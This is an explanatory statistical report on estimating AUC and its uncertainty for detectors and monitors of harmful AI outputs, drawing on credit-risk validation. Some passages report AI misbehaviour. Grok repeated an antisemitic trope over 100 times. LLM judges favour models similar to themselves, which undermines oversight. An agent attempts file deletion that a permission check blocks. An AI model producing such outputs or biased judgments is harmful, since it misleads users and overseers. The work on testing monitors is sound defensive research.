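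Credit models routinely include shocks of this kind. CreditRisk+, a widely used portfolio model, multiplies the default probability of every borrower in a sector by a shared random factor, according to *Modelling Correlations in Portfolio Credit Risk*. *Dynamic Estimation of Credit Rating Transition Probabilities* (2009) found that separating broad industry sectors improved the fit of models of rating changes substantially more than adding one or two measures of the wider economy. This is some evidence that industries matter, but it does not establish that sector shocks move the AUC much, because the score would also have to work better in some sectors than in others. When Xu simulated moderate shocks to groups of loans, a monitor designed to detect changes in the link between scores and outcomes raised an alarm in 3.6% to 6.4% of runs, compared with 4.8% to 7.4% under common shocks.

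### One year is one draw of the economy

A single year contains one value of the common shock and one set of sector shocks. All of that year's defaulters experienced the same ones, so comparing them with one another cannot show what a different year would have done. Let τ² be the variance of the true yearly AUC around its long-run average. With plentiful non-defaulters, a one-year estimate then varies around the long-run average with a variance of about

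τ² + Va/m,

where Va is the typical variance of placement values within a year and m is the number of defaulters. DeLong's formula and the ordinary bootstrap estimate only Va/m. Finding more defaults from the same year reduces that term and leaves τ² unchanged.

If the four years in the sector example are equally likely, the long-run AUC is 0.80 and τ is 0.053. Under a normal approximation, a 95% interval computed from one year's data contains that year's AUC 95% of the time but 0.80 only about 65% of the time. With ten times as many borrowers, the interval would be much narrower, so it would contain 0.80 only about 48% of the time and be a worse guide to the next year's AUC.

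It is hard to tell how large τ is in practice. The AUCs of the Standard & Poor's ratings vary between years by about as much as their standard errors predict. A chi-square test of equal AUCs gives a statistic of 7.7, compared with an average of 9 if the differences were due to chance alone. But the standard errors are so large that the test could easily fail to detect a τ of 0.01 or even 0.02.

Xu had far more events, about 300 early repayments a month on average. To estimate how much of the monthly variation in AUC came from sampling error, Xu kept each month's loans and number of early repayments, held the relation between scores and repayment constant, and redrew which loans were repaid early. For a model retrained every year, the redraws reproduced 78% of the variance in 2004–2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% in 2016–2025 (48% to 100%). Both intervals include 100%, so there may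 have been no extra variation. For a model left unchanged from 2003, the redraws reproduced only 60% of the variance in 2004–2015. With five positives a month instead of 300, sampling error would be nearly eight times larger and would hide any such extra variation.

A bank can estimate τ more precisely only with data from more years. Blöchlinger argues that the errors of good forecasts must be uncorrelated from year to year, because forecasters can take last year's outcome into account. If so, ten years of data give ten separate draws. But a score that nobody updates may have the same error in every year of a long property slump, and those years would then not count as separate draws. Ten years is also a long record for a bank. The Basel Committee calls ten yearly default rates a long series and notes that the Basel II proposals accept five. Even if a bank knew ten yearly AUCs exactly, a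 95% interval for τ would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, assuming that the AUCs are normally distributed.

### Counting the same default many times

A bank can make a short record look longer by starting a new cohort of borrowers every month. *The Predictive Accuracy of Credit Ratings* (Orth, 2010) examines this practice with Standard & Poor's ratings of 5,151 North American companies. The data contain 512,685 monthly observations but only 609 defaults. In one example, a company is rated BB at the start of 2009 and CCC at the start of 2010, then defaults in October 2010. With a two-year horizon, the default counts in both the January 2009 and January 2010 cohorts.

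With monthly cohorts and a one-year horizon, the same default can count twelve times. Suppose that the correlation between two cohorts' accuracy ratios equals the share of the year they have in common: 11/12 for cohorts one month apart, 10/12 for two months, and so on. Over a long record, the variance of the average accuracy ratio is then

1 + 2 × (11/12 + 10/12 + … + 1/12) = 12

times what it would be for independent cohorts. Orth's 223 monthly cohorts would carry about as much information as 19 separate ones, and a standard error that ignored the overlap would be 3.5 times too small. The correlations that Orth measured between neighbouring cohorts ranged from 0.54 to 0.95, depending on the horizon and the measure of accuracy.

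Orth offers two corrections. One adds the correlations between cohorts to the variance formula, and the other resamples borrowers, keeping each borrower's observations together. For one-year predictions, the pooled accuracy ratio was 0.820, with a standard error of 0.011 from resampling borrowers. Discarding overlapping cohorts also avoids the problem but loses information. When Orth compared two versions of the rating scale, using only non-overlapping cohorts raised the standard errors by 89% on average.

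These corrections account for repeated borrowers, but not for shocks that borrowers share. Resampling borrowers treats each one as independent, so if a property slump caused thirty defaults, they would count as thirty separate pieces of evidence about the score.

### How far credit practice deals with correlated defaults

Credit practice has made the most progress on calibration, where ignoring correlation causes the most obvious errors. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) applies a corrected binomial test to data that the European Banking Authority collected between 2017 and 2024. According to a digest by the consultancy iason, the standard test classed 16.7% of exposures to small and medium-sized companies as miscalibrated, compared with about 3% under realistic assumptions.

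A corrected test still needs a value for the asset correlation. If the value is too low, the test rejects good forecasts, and if it is too high, the test accepts bad ones. Regulators' values are a poor default. *The Calibration of the IRB Supervisory Formula* reports that several studies have found actual correlations to be materially lower. Blöchlinger estimated a correlation of about 6.5% from the yearly default rates of companies rated by Standard & Poor's.

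Practitioners still mainly use within-sample standard errors for AUC. A Basel Committee study warns that ranking tests that assume independence are likely to be biased on credit portfolios, yet it recommends the usual AUC intervals. According to Xu, the European Central Bank's validation statistic compares a model's current AUC with its AUC at development, using a Hanley-McNeil standard error. That standard error doesn't account for differences between years, so a bad result may reflect a change in which sectors are failing rather than a worse model.

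*The accuracy of credit scoring receiver operating characteristic*, by Christodoulakis and Satchell, addresses the problem more directly. It derives ROC confidence intervals for normally distributed scores, examines how macroeconomic shocks affect them, and extends the method to skewed scores. In the normal model, a shock that adds the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but one that narrows the gap between the mean scores of defaulters and non-defaulters lowers it. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, narrowing the gap from 1.2 to 0.9 reduces the AUC from 0.80 to 0.74. To build such shocks into an interval, an analyst needs to know how much they typically change the gap, which can't be estimated from one year of defaults.

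The usual intervals are therefore reasonable for the AUC in the year tested, once the analyst has accounted for repeated borrowers. They are too narrow for the AUC in other years if the score works better in some sectors than in others. The same distinction matters for harmful AI outputs that share a cause. A bank can at least report the number of defaults in each sector and their average placement value. From the example's figures, a reader could then calculate that the AUC would fall to 0.725 if developers made up three-quarters of the defaults, but could not do the same for a sector that has not yet had a default.

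## Harmful outputs that share a cause

Harmful AI outputs can occur in batches, like loan defaults in a property slump. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the Grok team attributed the behavior to a single code update, which restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. A tester who collected those posts would have more than 100 harmful outputs, but they would mostly show how a detector ranks one trope.

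Outputs can share a cause at several levels:

- A tester samples the same prompt many times and gets several versions of one harmful answer.
- A red team, whose job is to attack the model and find its weaknesses, writes one prompt template and fills it with different requests.
- A user finds wording that works and keeps using it.
- A flaw in training produces the same failure in many unrelated conversations.
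- Every output in the test comes from one version of the model.

Several of these often occur together. In the test by Gautam and colleagues, the ten unsafe runs behind each AUC contain 80 conversations, all from one altered model facing the same eight scenarios. The researchers used only one set of scenarios because measuring the effect of changing it would have taken far more computing than they had available.

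### From a shared cause to correlated scores

As with loan defaults, a shared cause makes the AUC less certain only if it also makes placement values similar. This is likely with harmful outputs, because variants of a template share the wording, topic and style that the detector uses to score them. If the detector misses one variant, it will probably miss the others.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) shows how much AUC can depend on the source of the positives. It tested probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on malicious prompts from nine datasets. Each probe was tested on a dataset excluded from its training. Against one shared pool of benign prompts, the AUC of the probes for a Llama model ranged from 0.800 to 0.983 across the datasets. Retraining the probe for each dataset may explain some of this range, but sampling error explains little, since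 each dataset had 2,000 examples.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers of malicious prompts scored 8 to 16 percentage points higher under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets, than when tested on an entire dataset held out from training.

The nine AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.07. If the pooled placement values of all the malicious prompts vary as much as Hanley and McNeil's exponential model implies, the values for two prompts from the same dataset have a correlation of roughly 0.11. Even a correlation this small greatly increases the variance of the AUC when many positives come from the same dataset.

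### The effective number of positives

Suppose a test has m positives in groups of k, and let ρ be the correlation between the placement values of two positives in the same group. The sum of one group's placement values has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so its variance is

k × Va + k(k − 1) × ρ × Va = k × Va × [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where Va is the variance of a single placement value. With independent positives it would be k × Va. The factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is therefore the amount by which clustering inflates the positives' share of the AUC's variance. Dividing m by it gives the effective number of positives.

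If 20 harmful outputs come from 4 templates, with 5 per template and a within-template correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 20 outputs then provide as much information as 20/4.2 = 4.8 independent ones, and the standard error is √4.2 = 2.05 times as large as with 20 independent outputs.

Generating more variants barely raises the effective number, which approaches the number of groups divided by ρ as k grows. Here that limit is 4/0.8 = 5, so a million variants of these four templates would be worth about five independent outputs. Similarly, if ρ were 0.11, 100 malicious prompts from one dataset would be worth about 8, and adding more could never raise that above about 9.

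Groups of unequal size can reduce the effective number even further. Suppose a test set contains 100 near-copies of one message, all with the same placement value, and 10 unrelated harmful outputs. The effective number is 110²/(100² + 10) ≈ 1.2. Keeping only one copy would raise it to 11, although the AUC would then describe distinct messages instead of all harmful outputs.

Several studies have measured ρ for language models' answers. Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used maths questions generated from templates and programming tasks drawn from software repositories. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) generated questions about industrial maintenance from a set of rules. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put each of 120 prompts to four models five times, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. The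 last column applies the design effect to 100 cases.

| Cases that share a source | Cases per group | ρ | Independent cases that 100 are worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers to one prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 17 |
| Ratings of one item | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 11 to 18 |
| Maths questions from one template | 10 | 0.74 | 13 |
| Maintenance questions from one rule | about 45 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Programming tasks from one repository | 20 | 0.04 | 59 |

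These correlations describe the models' answers, not a detector's scores, so a tester cannot simply copy them. But they suggest that a correlation of 0.8 is realistic for variants of a template, and that looser groupings can have much lower correlations.

If 20 independent harmful outputs all rank above every benign one, the one-sided 95% lower bound for the AUC is 0.86. This calculation requires independent pairs of a harmful and a benign output. Four templates can supply only four such pairs, using one harmful output from each, so the bound falls to 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47, which is below chance. Putting the effective number of 4.8 into the same formula would give 0.53, but the tester would need to know ρ, which the tester can't estimate from a perfectly ranked sample because every placement value is 1.

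### Corrections for clustered positives

The following invented test has 20 harmful outputs from four templates and many independent benign outputs.

| Template | Placement values | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| A | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.89, 0.82, 0.76, 0.70, 0.63 | 0.76 |

The estimated AUC is 0.92, and an analysis of variance gives an estimate of 0.79 for ρ. Ignoring the tiny contribution of the benign outputs, the ordinary DeLong standard error is 0.024, which gives a 95% interval of 0.873 to 0.967.

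**Clustered DeLong.** Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to clustered data in 1997. Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides software for it. The calculation for the positives has three steps.

1. For each template, add up the differences between its placement values and the estimated AUC. The totals are 0.35, 0.30, 0.15 and −0.80.
2. Square the totals and add them, which gives 0.875.
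3. Multiply by the number of templates divided by that number minus one, here 4/3, and divide by the square of the number of positives, 20². The result is 0.0029.

The method treats the negatives the same way and adds a third term for clusters that contain both classes. Both of these terms are negligible in this example, so the standard error is √0.0029 = 0.054. That is 2.2 times DeLong's figure, slightly more than the design effect implies, because outputs that share a template vary less than independent ones and DeLong's method therefore also underestimates Va.

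When all templates have the same number of outputs, Obuchowski's standard error is the standard error of the template averages. Even if the four averages here were normally distributed, a multiplier of 1.96 would give only 86% coverage. The t multiplier for four averages is 3.18, which gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.99 when the calculation is done on the logit scale. In simulations of detection rates, Anglin likewise found that accurate intervals for clustered texts need both an effective sample size and a multiplier suited to the number of clusters.

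A cluster bootstrap draws templates with replacement, keeps every output of each template it draws, and recomputes the AUC. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this on simulated antibody tests with 100 animals and six samples from each. When nearly all the variation was between animals and each animal was either always positive or always negative, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage was only 55% to 57%, compared with 94% for the cluster bootstrap.

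Those simulations had 60 positive animals, whereas four templates allow only 35 different resamples, and the bootstrap standard error is about 13% too small. In the example, the percentile interval runs from 0.815 to 0.985. The tester also needs to resample the harmful templates separately from the benign outputs, because if 1,000 benign outputs and four harmful templates were pooled, about 2% of resamples would contain no harmful output.

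A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the outputs within each chosen template, but it still cannot add a template to the four in the data. Pang and colleagues found that this method gave wider intervals, with coverage of up to 99% when samples from the same animal were almost uncorrelated.

Qiu measured coverage with so few groups, using the scores of real AI systems on programming tasks. A bootstrap of whole repositories had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With a single repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has no width. An interval that ignored the clustering had 83% coverage in that case, because ρ was only about 0.04.

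Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed using clustered standard errors, a similar correction, for a language model's average benchmark score. The formula starts with the ordinary squared standard error. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, it adds the product of their deviations from the average score, divided by the square of the total number of questions. If the questions in a cluster are uncorrelated, the extra terms cancel on average. If they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

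With real scores from Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Miller's formula, applied to the 20 placement values, gives a standard error of 0.047. Obuchowski's figure is higher mainly because it includes a factor of 4/3 that Miller's formula lacks. This difference becomes negligible with hundreds of clusters.

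| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary DeLong | 0.024 | 0.873 to 0.967 |
| Miller's formula | 0.047 | 0.828 to 1.012 |
| Bootstrap of whole templates, percentile | 0.047 | 0.815 to 0.985 |
| Obuchowski | 0.054 | 0.814 to 1.026 |
| Obuchowski, logit scale, multiplier 3.18 | 0.054 before conversion | 0.527 to 0.992 |

Miller's proposal has since become easier to use, for example through *evalci* (2026), a Python library that includes clustered standard errors. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that clustered standard errors are not enough for small benchmarks. In simulations with 3 to 100 clustered questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage. Only a Bayesian model did, by treating each cluster's accuracy as a draw from a common distribution. The main simulations favoured this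 model because the data came from the distributions it assumed. The model also applies to right-or-wrong answers, not placement values, and with four templates its result would depend heavily on the prior belief about how much templates differ.

Econometricians have other corrections for small numbers of clusters, but Qiu points out that they too rely on the clusters in the sample. One of them, the wild cluster bootstrap, usually picks clusters at random and flips the signs of all the deviations in each. Four clusters allow only 16 sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 12.5%.

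None of these methods can account for templates that the tester has not seen. Suppose that one template in ten produces outputs that the detector ranks badly. A sample drawn from four templates has a 66% chance of including none of the bad templates, whether it contains 20 outputs or 20,000. If 20 outputs each came from a different template, the chance would be 12%.

Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results or a pilot study with at least 15 sources, and multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). This restored coverage for average accuracy to between 93% and 98%, even for tasks from a single repository. The method works well for accuracy partly because the variance of a right-or-wrong score can be calculated from its average. The variance of placement values can't be calculated this way, so anyone testing a detector also needs an outside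 estimate of Va.

One option is to use the effective number, 4.8, in the Hanley-McNeil shortcut, which in the example gives a standard error of 0.086 and a lower limit of 0.75. The result depends on the exponential model and on a value of ρ taken from other templates. Qiu warns that ρ can differ between models even on the same benchmark.

### When harmful and benign outputs share prompts

Clustering is less of a problem if each prompt produces both harmful and benign outputs. A prompt on a sensitive topic may raise the scores of all its outputs without changing their order, so the shared effect partly cancels when the tester compares harmful outputs with benign ones.

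Suppose that 80% of the variance in scores comes from the prompt, and that a test has 20 harmful and 20 benign outputs. If the harmful outputs come from four prompts and the benign ones from four others, the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation 0.65 times that of a single score. If both sets come from the same four prompts, with five harmful and five benign outputs per prompt, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.14 times that of a single score.

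Obuchowski's third term measures this effect. When a prompt raises all scores, its harmful outputs have unusually high placement values, and unusually few harmful outputs outrank its benign ones. These deviations have opposite signs, so the third term is negative and reduces the variance.

The term can also be positive if the detector separates the classes very well on some prompts and poorly on others. It takes both signs in Cleveland Clinic's example, in which two readers rated the same 65 arteries in 36 patients. Having multiple arteries from the same patient increased the variance of one reader's AUC by about 9% and reduced the other's by about 1%.

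When the infected animals in Pang and colleagues' simulations also contributed one sample from before infection, the cluster bootstrap interval narrowed from 0.110 to 0.094. The ordinary bootstrap still had only 63% to 65% coverage, because 40 of the 100 animals were always negative and the other 60 were mostly positive.

Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, mixed the classes more thoroughly by randomly making each measurement positive or negative. Scores had a correlation of 0.8 within a person and 0.5 within a family, yet average coverage was 93.8% for DeLong's interval and 93.5% for Obuchowski's. A tester therefore needs to know both how the classes are spread across prompts and how strongly the outputs are correlated.

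When two detectors score the same outputs, the difference between their AUCs can be more precise than either AUC alone, because an unusually easy template helps both detectors. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about comparing language models that answered the same prompts. A correction for clustering would have made the paper's comparisons look less precise than they were.

A typical test has little of this protection, because its benign outputs come from ordinary traffic and its harmful ones from a few attacks. Using benign answers to the attack prompts would narrow the interval, but the AUC would then measure how well the detector separates harmful from benign answers to attacks, rather than harmful answers from ordinary traffic. Four shared prompts would still be a very small sample.

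### Blind spots that no resampling can reveal

If all the positives come from one model version, the tester is in the same position as a bank with one year of defaults. A bootstrap cannot show how the AUC would change after the next round of training.

A detector has a second kind of blind spot when it makes the same mistakes as the model it monitors or the models that label its test data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

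This affects judgments as well as answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

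Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the same formula as for a group of n positives.

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
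- *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges were worth about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, even when they agreed unanimously. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

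Most of this evidence concerns factual questions and general judging tasks, so the correlations may differ for harmful outputs. But the mechanism applies to a detector's test set whenever language models decide which outputs count as confirmed positives. If those models miss the same outputs as the detector, the test set will not include the detector's worst failures.

In the earlier example, 10% of harmful outputs are hard to detect, with a placement value of 0.60 instead of 0.99, and the true AUC is 0.951. If the labelling models label 95% of the easy outputs as harmful but only 20% of the hard ones, hard outputs make up 2.3% of the confirmed positives, and the estimated AUC is about 0.981. With 1,000 independent confirmed positives, the 95% interval would run from about 0.977 to 0.985. Collecting more positives with the same labelling models would narrow the interval but not move it toward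 the true AUC.

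## Finding more positives without changing the question

A tester with only five positives has the same problem as a bank with a low-default portfolio, such as loans to governments or large companies. Banks add evidence from other years, other lenders, milder events and outside ratings. The extra cases narrow the interval around an AUC, but the AUC may then measure something other than the harm the tester cares about.

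### How supervisors handle scarce defaults

Bank supervisors have worked on this problem since Basel II. The Basel Committee's *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005) answered banks' questions about portfolios with little loss data, and the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2023) published a handbook on validating rating systems.

The most specific British guidance concerns default probabilities and comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority. Under its *Internal ratings based (IRB) approaches*, a bank whose rating system has 20 or fewer defaults and no reliable outside data should set its estimate at the upper end of a confidence interval and allow for correlation between defaults. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) develops a method for such cases. If none of 1,000 independent borrowers defaults, for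 example, the naive estimate is zero, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.3%.

An upper limit guards against setting the default probability too low. It does not show whether the score ranks borrowers correctly, and Pluto and Tasche's method assumes that the rating grades are already in the right order.

Supervisors can also decide that a portfolio has too few defaults for a bank to use its own model. The PRA's *Credit risk* (2024) describes a proposal to restrict internal models for lending to banks, large companies and governments. The PRA's new statement, *Credit risk internal ratings based approach* (2024), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

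To check the order, a bank needs more evidence about risky borrowers. Each of the usual sources has a counterpart for detectors.

| What banks do | Counterpart for a detector | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pool years, countries or banks | Pool outputs from several model versions | The score ranks cases equally well in every group |
| Use late payment in place of default | Use near misses in place of harm | The score ranks milder events as it ranks severe ones |
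| Compare with external ratings | Compare with another detector | The other ranking is right about the rare cases |
| Ask experts to review the ratings | Ask experts to rank outputs | Experts recognise the harm without relying on the score |
| No close equivalent | Plant harmful outputs or hire a red team | The detector ranks artificial harm as it ranks natural harm |

### Pooling countries, banks and model versions

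By 2005, private banking associations had begun to pool default data, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision thought could especially help smaller banks. The PRA also lets mortgage lenders with few defaults use external data to help rank borrowers, and expects them to compare default rates when they argue that the external loans resemble their own. But similar default rates are weak evidence that the score ranks both groups equally well, because the AUC does not depend on how common defaults are.

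When a bank uses one model for medium-sized companies in several countries, the PRA also asks it to show that the model ranks borrowers correctly in each country and to specify how many defaults a meaningful check requires. If the bank can't show that the ranking is correct in each country, the model is unlikely to comply, however cautious its estimates appear.

But banks often pool countries because each has too few defaults for such a check. Suppose five countries have ten defaulters each, and placement values have a standard deviation of 0.13, as in the example with five harmful outputs. The pooled AUC then has a standard error of 0.018, but the difference in AUC between one country and the other four has a standard error of 0.046. If the AUC in that country were 0.09 lower, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time.

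Pooling model versions can also distort the AUC even when the detector works equally well on each. Suppose it has an AUC of 0.80 on both an old and a new version, and each version supplies 500 benign outputs. The new version's outputs are longer, which raises their scores so much that they all rank above every output from the old version. The pooled AUC is 0.85 if 18 of the 20 harmful outputs come from the new version, 0.65 if 10 do and 0.45 if 2 do. Comparing each harmful output only with benign outputs from its own version gives 0.80 in all three cases.

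That correction removes differences in score levels, but it cannot make an old model's failures representative of a new one's, because later training may have eliminated some kinds of harm and introduced others. The PRA applies a similar principle to banks, counting only defaults from periods relevant to validating the current rating system towards the threshold of 20. Pooled outputs may also share causes, which would make the effective sample size smaller than the number of outputs.

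### When the model under the detector changes

Some detectors read a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a text. Updating the model can change those numbers even if the text stays the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated this with a balanced set of 10,000 news-site comments, each labelled toxic or not. The researchers trained a simple classifier on embeddings from Qwen language models, then disturbed the test embeddings while keeping the classifier fixed.

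The AUC started between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% with disturbances below 0.01 on the study's scale, but a disturbance of 0.028 reduced it to 0.498, no better than chance. Monitoring confidence alone would have given a team little warning, because the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 and 72% of its errors came with confidence above 0.8.

The study did not test a real pair of model versions, and real updates may change embeddings differently, a limitation stated in the paper. The disturbances it tested may also be larger than described. The paper describes a setting of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but its formula for random noise applies the 0.02 to each of up to 1,024 coordinates. With 896 coordinates, the combined noise would be 0.02 × √896 = 0.60 times the length of the embedding, enough to turn it by about 31 degrees.

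The study also reports a collapse after the researchers added the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector shifts all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and should barely change their order. The results are a good reason to retest a detector after every update, but they do not show how far the AUC would fall after a real update.

Even five old positives can help with that retest if the tester runs their texts through the new model and compares their scores with those of current benign outputs. If the detector now ranked at random, five independent placement values would have a 1 in 120 chance of averaging above 0.80. Five cases can therefore reveal a complete loss of ranking ability, but they could easily miss a fall in AUC from 0.93 to 0.88.

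### Near misses, outside rankings and experts

Mortgage lenders with too few defaults to test a ranking may use a model that ranks borrowers by their risk of early arrears. The PRA accepts this if the lender calibrates the model conservatively, because arrears tend to correlate with default. The substitution fails if the score is good at identifying people who pay late but poor at identifying those who stop paying altogether.

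For an AI agent, a near miss might be an attempt to delete files that a permission check blocked. Suppose a tester has five harmful outputs and 200 near misses, all independent, with the same spread of placement values as before. The standard error of the AUC is 0.058 for the harmful outputs and 0.009 for the near misses. The near misses give a more accurate estimate on average if their true AUC is within about 0.057 of the AUC for real harm. But five harmful outputs are too few to check this, since a difference of 0.11 could easily go unnoticed. The interval from the near misses would be only 0.036 wide, so it could exclude the AUC for real harm most of the time.

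Banks can also compare their estimates with external ratings. Basel II requires them to use relevant external data for comparison, although Tasche notes that in continental Europe only a minority of corporate borrowers have an agency rating. The Basel Committee study describes such benchmarking as a complement to statistical validation, not a substitute. It also warns that the match between a bank's grades and an agency's can change from year to year unless both rate borrowers in the same way.

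A bank that copies an agency's ratings gains no independent check on them. The PRA expects banks that rely mainly on agency ratings to collect and analyse other information too. A bank with no information beyond agency ratings for a significant part of its portfolio would not meet the PRA's requirements for using internal ratings.

The counterpart for a detector is a comparison with another detector, but overall agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose one detector ranks five harmful outputs above 1,000 benign ones, while another ranks the five last and keeps the benign outputs in the same order. Their rank correlation is 0.97, yet their estimated AUCs are 1 and 0. The disagreements are more useful than the correlation because reviewers can search them for missed harm.

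Tasche describes credit-rating systems in which experts can override a statistical score, and reports that qualitative validation is commonly considered at least as important as quantitative validation. For a detector, experts could rank a sample of outputs by how dangerous they seem, and the tester could compare that order with the detector's. This produces many ordered pairs and does not require any confirmed cases of serious harm. However, the detector may agree with experts about mildly worrying outputs and still miss the serious ones. Experts who can see the detector's scores may also follow them instead of judging independently.

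### Planted and red-team positives

A developer can add positives by writing harmful outputs or paying a red team to elicit them, whereas a bank cannot create representative defaulters. This is often the only practical way to test a detector on harm that has never occurred in ordinary use. The resulting AUC applies to natural cases only if the detector ranks artificial cases as it would rank natural ones.

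Artificial positives are easy to produce in large numbers, so they can dominate the estimate. If a tester adds 95 planted outputs with an average placement value of 0.99 to the five natural ones, the AUC rises from 0.930 to 0.987. Almost all the extra precision is about how well the detector finds planted harm. Reporting the two groups separately makes it clear that the evidence about natural harm still comes from five cases.

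Planted outputs can be too easy to detect if one person or model wrote them all, because the detector may recognise the style instead of the harm. A tester can check for this by asking the same source for benign outputs. If these score much higher than ordinary benign outputs, style explains part of the apparent success. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that performance dropped on unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that the source of the cases can matter a great deal.

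Red-team outputs can instead be too hard to detect. If the team keeps only attacks that get past the detector, the AUC will be lower than for harm in ordinary traffic.

Artificial cases are most informative when the detector fails on them. If it scores a harmful output below most benign ones, it has a real weakness, whoever wrote the output. But a high score on an artificial case doesn't show how the detector would rank the same kind of harm in a real conversation.

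### Reading only the highest scores

Developers can also search ordinary traffic for natural positives. The easiest method is to read the outputs with the highest scores, since harmful outputs should be most common there. But the detector's own scores then determine which positives are used to test it.

Suppose half of all harmful outputs are spread evenly across the top 1% of scores and the other half evenly across the remaining 99%. Suppose also that harm is so rare that nearly all outputs are benign. The two halves have average placement values of 0.995 and 0.495, so the true AUC is 0.745. If reviewers read only the top 1% and the developer treats everything else as benign, the measured AUC is about 0.995.

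This figure is almost useless for judging the detector, because the reviewers can find positives only in the top 1%. The measured AUC therefore cannot fall much below 0.99. A detector that assigned scores at random would also get about 0.995, although the reviewers would find far fewer positives. Finding more positives only makes the misleading estimate look more precise. With 100 of them, DeLong's standard error is 0.0003.

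Leaving out the unread outputs doesn't solve the problem, because the AUC would then compare harmful and benign outputs only within the top 1%. This detector ranks them no better than chance in that range, so the same labels would give an AUC of 0.5.

Banks have a similar problem with rejected applicants, because they never learn whether those applicants would have defaulted. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. Of the riskiest 2,000, 20% would default, compared with 5% of the next 4,000 and 1% of the safest 4,000. Ranking all applicants by these three grades gives an AUC of 0.78. If the bank rejects the riskiest grade, it can measure only the AUC among the rest, which is 0.67.

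The bank's error goes in the opposite direction from the developer's because the bank leaves out rejected applicants, while the developer labels unread outputs as benign. To measure the AUC for all applicants, the bank could lend to a random sample of those it would normally reject, but it would lose money on many of them. A developer can learn whether a low-scoring output is harmful just by having someone read it.

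### Reviewing a random sample at every score level

The remedy is to give every output some chance of review and then correct for the unequal chances. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records*, use this approach for medical records. If πᵢ is the probability that reviewers read output i, and output i is harmful while output j is benign, then

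weighted AUC = Σ cᵢⱼ/(πᵢπⱼ) ÷ Σ 1/(πᵢπⱼ).

Both sums run over all reviewed harmful-benign pairs, and cᵢⱼ is the pair's usual score of 1, ½ or 0. An output that had a 5% chance of review counts 20 times, because it stands for about 20 outputs like it.

Suppose the detector above scores a million outputs, 200 of them harmful. Reviewers read all 10,000 outputs in the top 1% and a random 5% of the others. They find 100 harmful outputs at the top, each with a weight of 1, and about five lower down, each with a weight of 20. With exactly five, and typical placement values, the weighted AUC is

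(100 × 0.995 + 5 × 20 × 0.495)/200 = 0.745.

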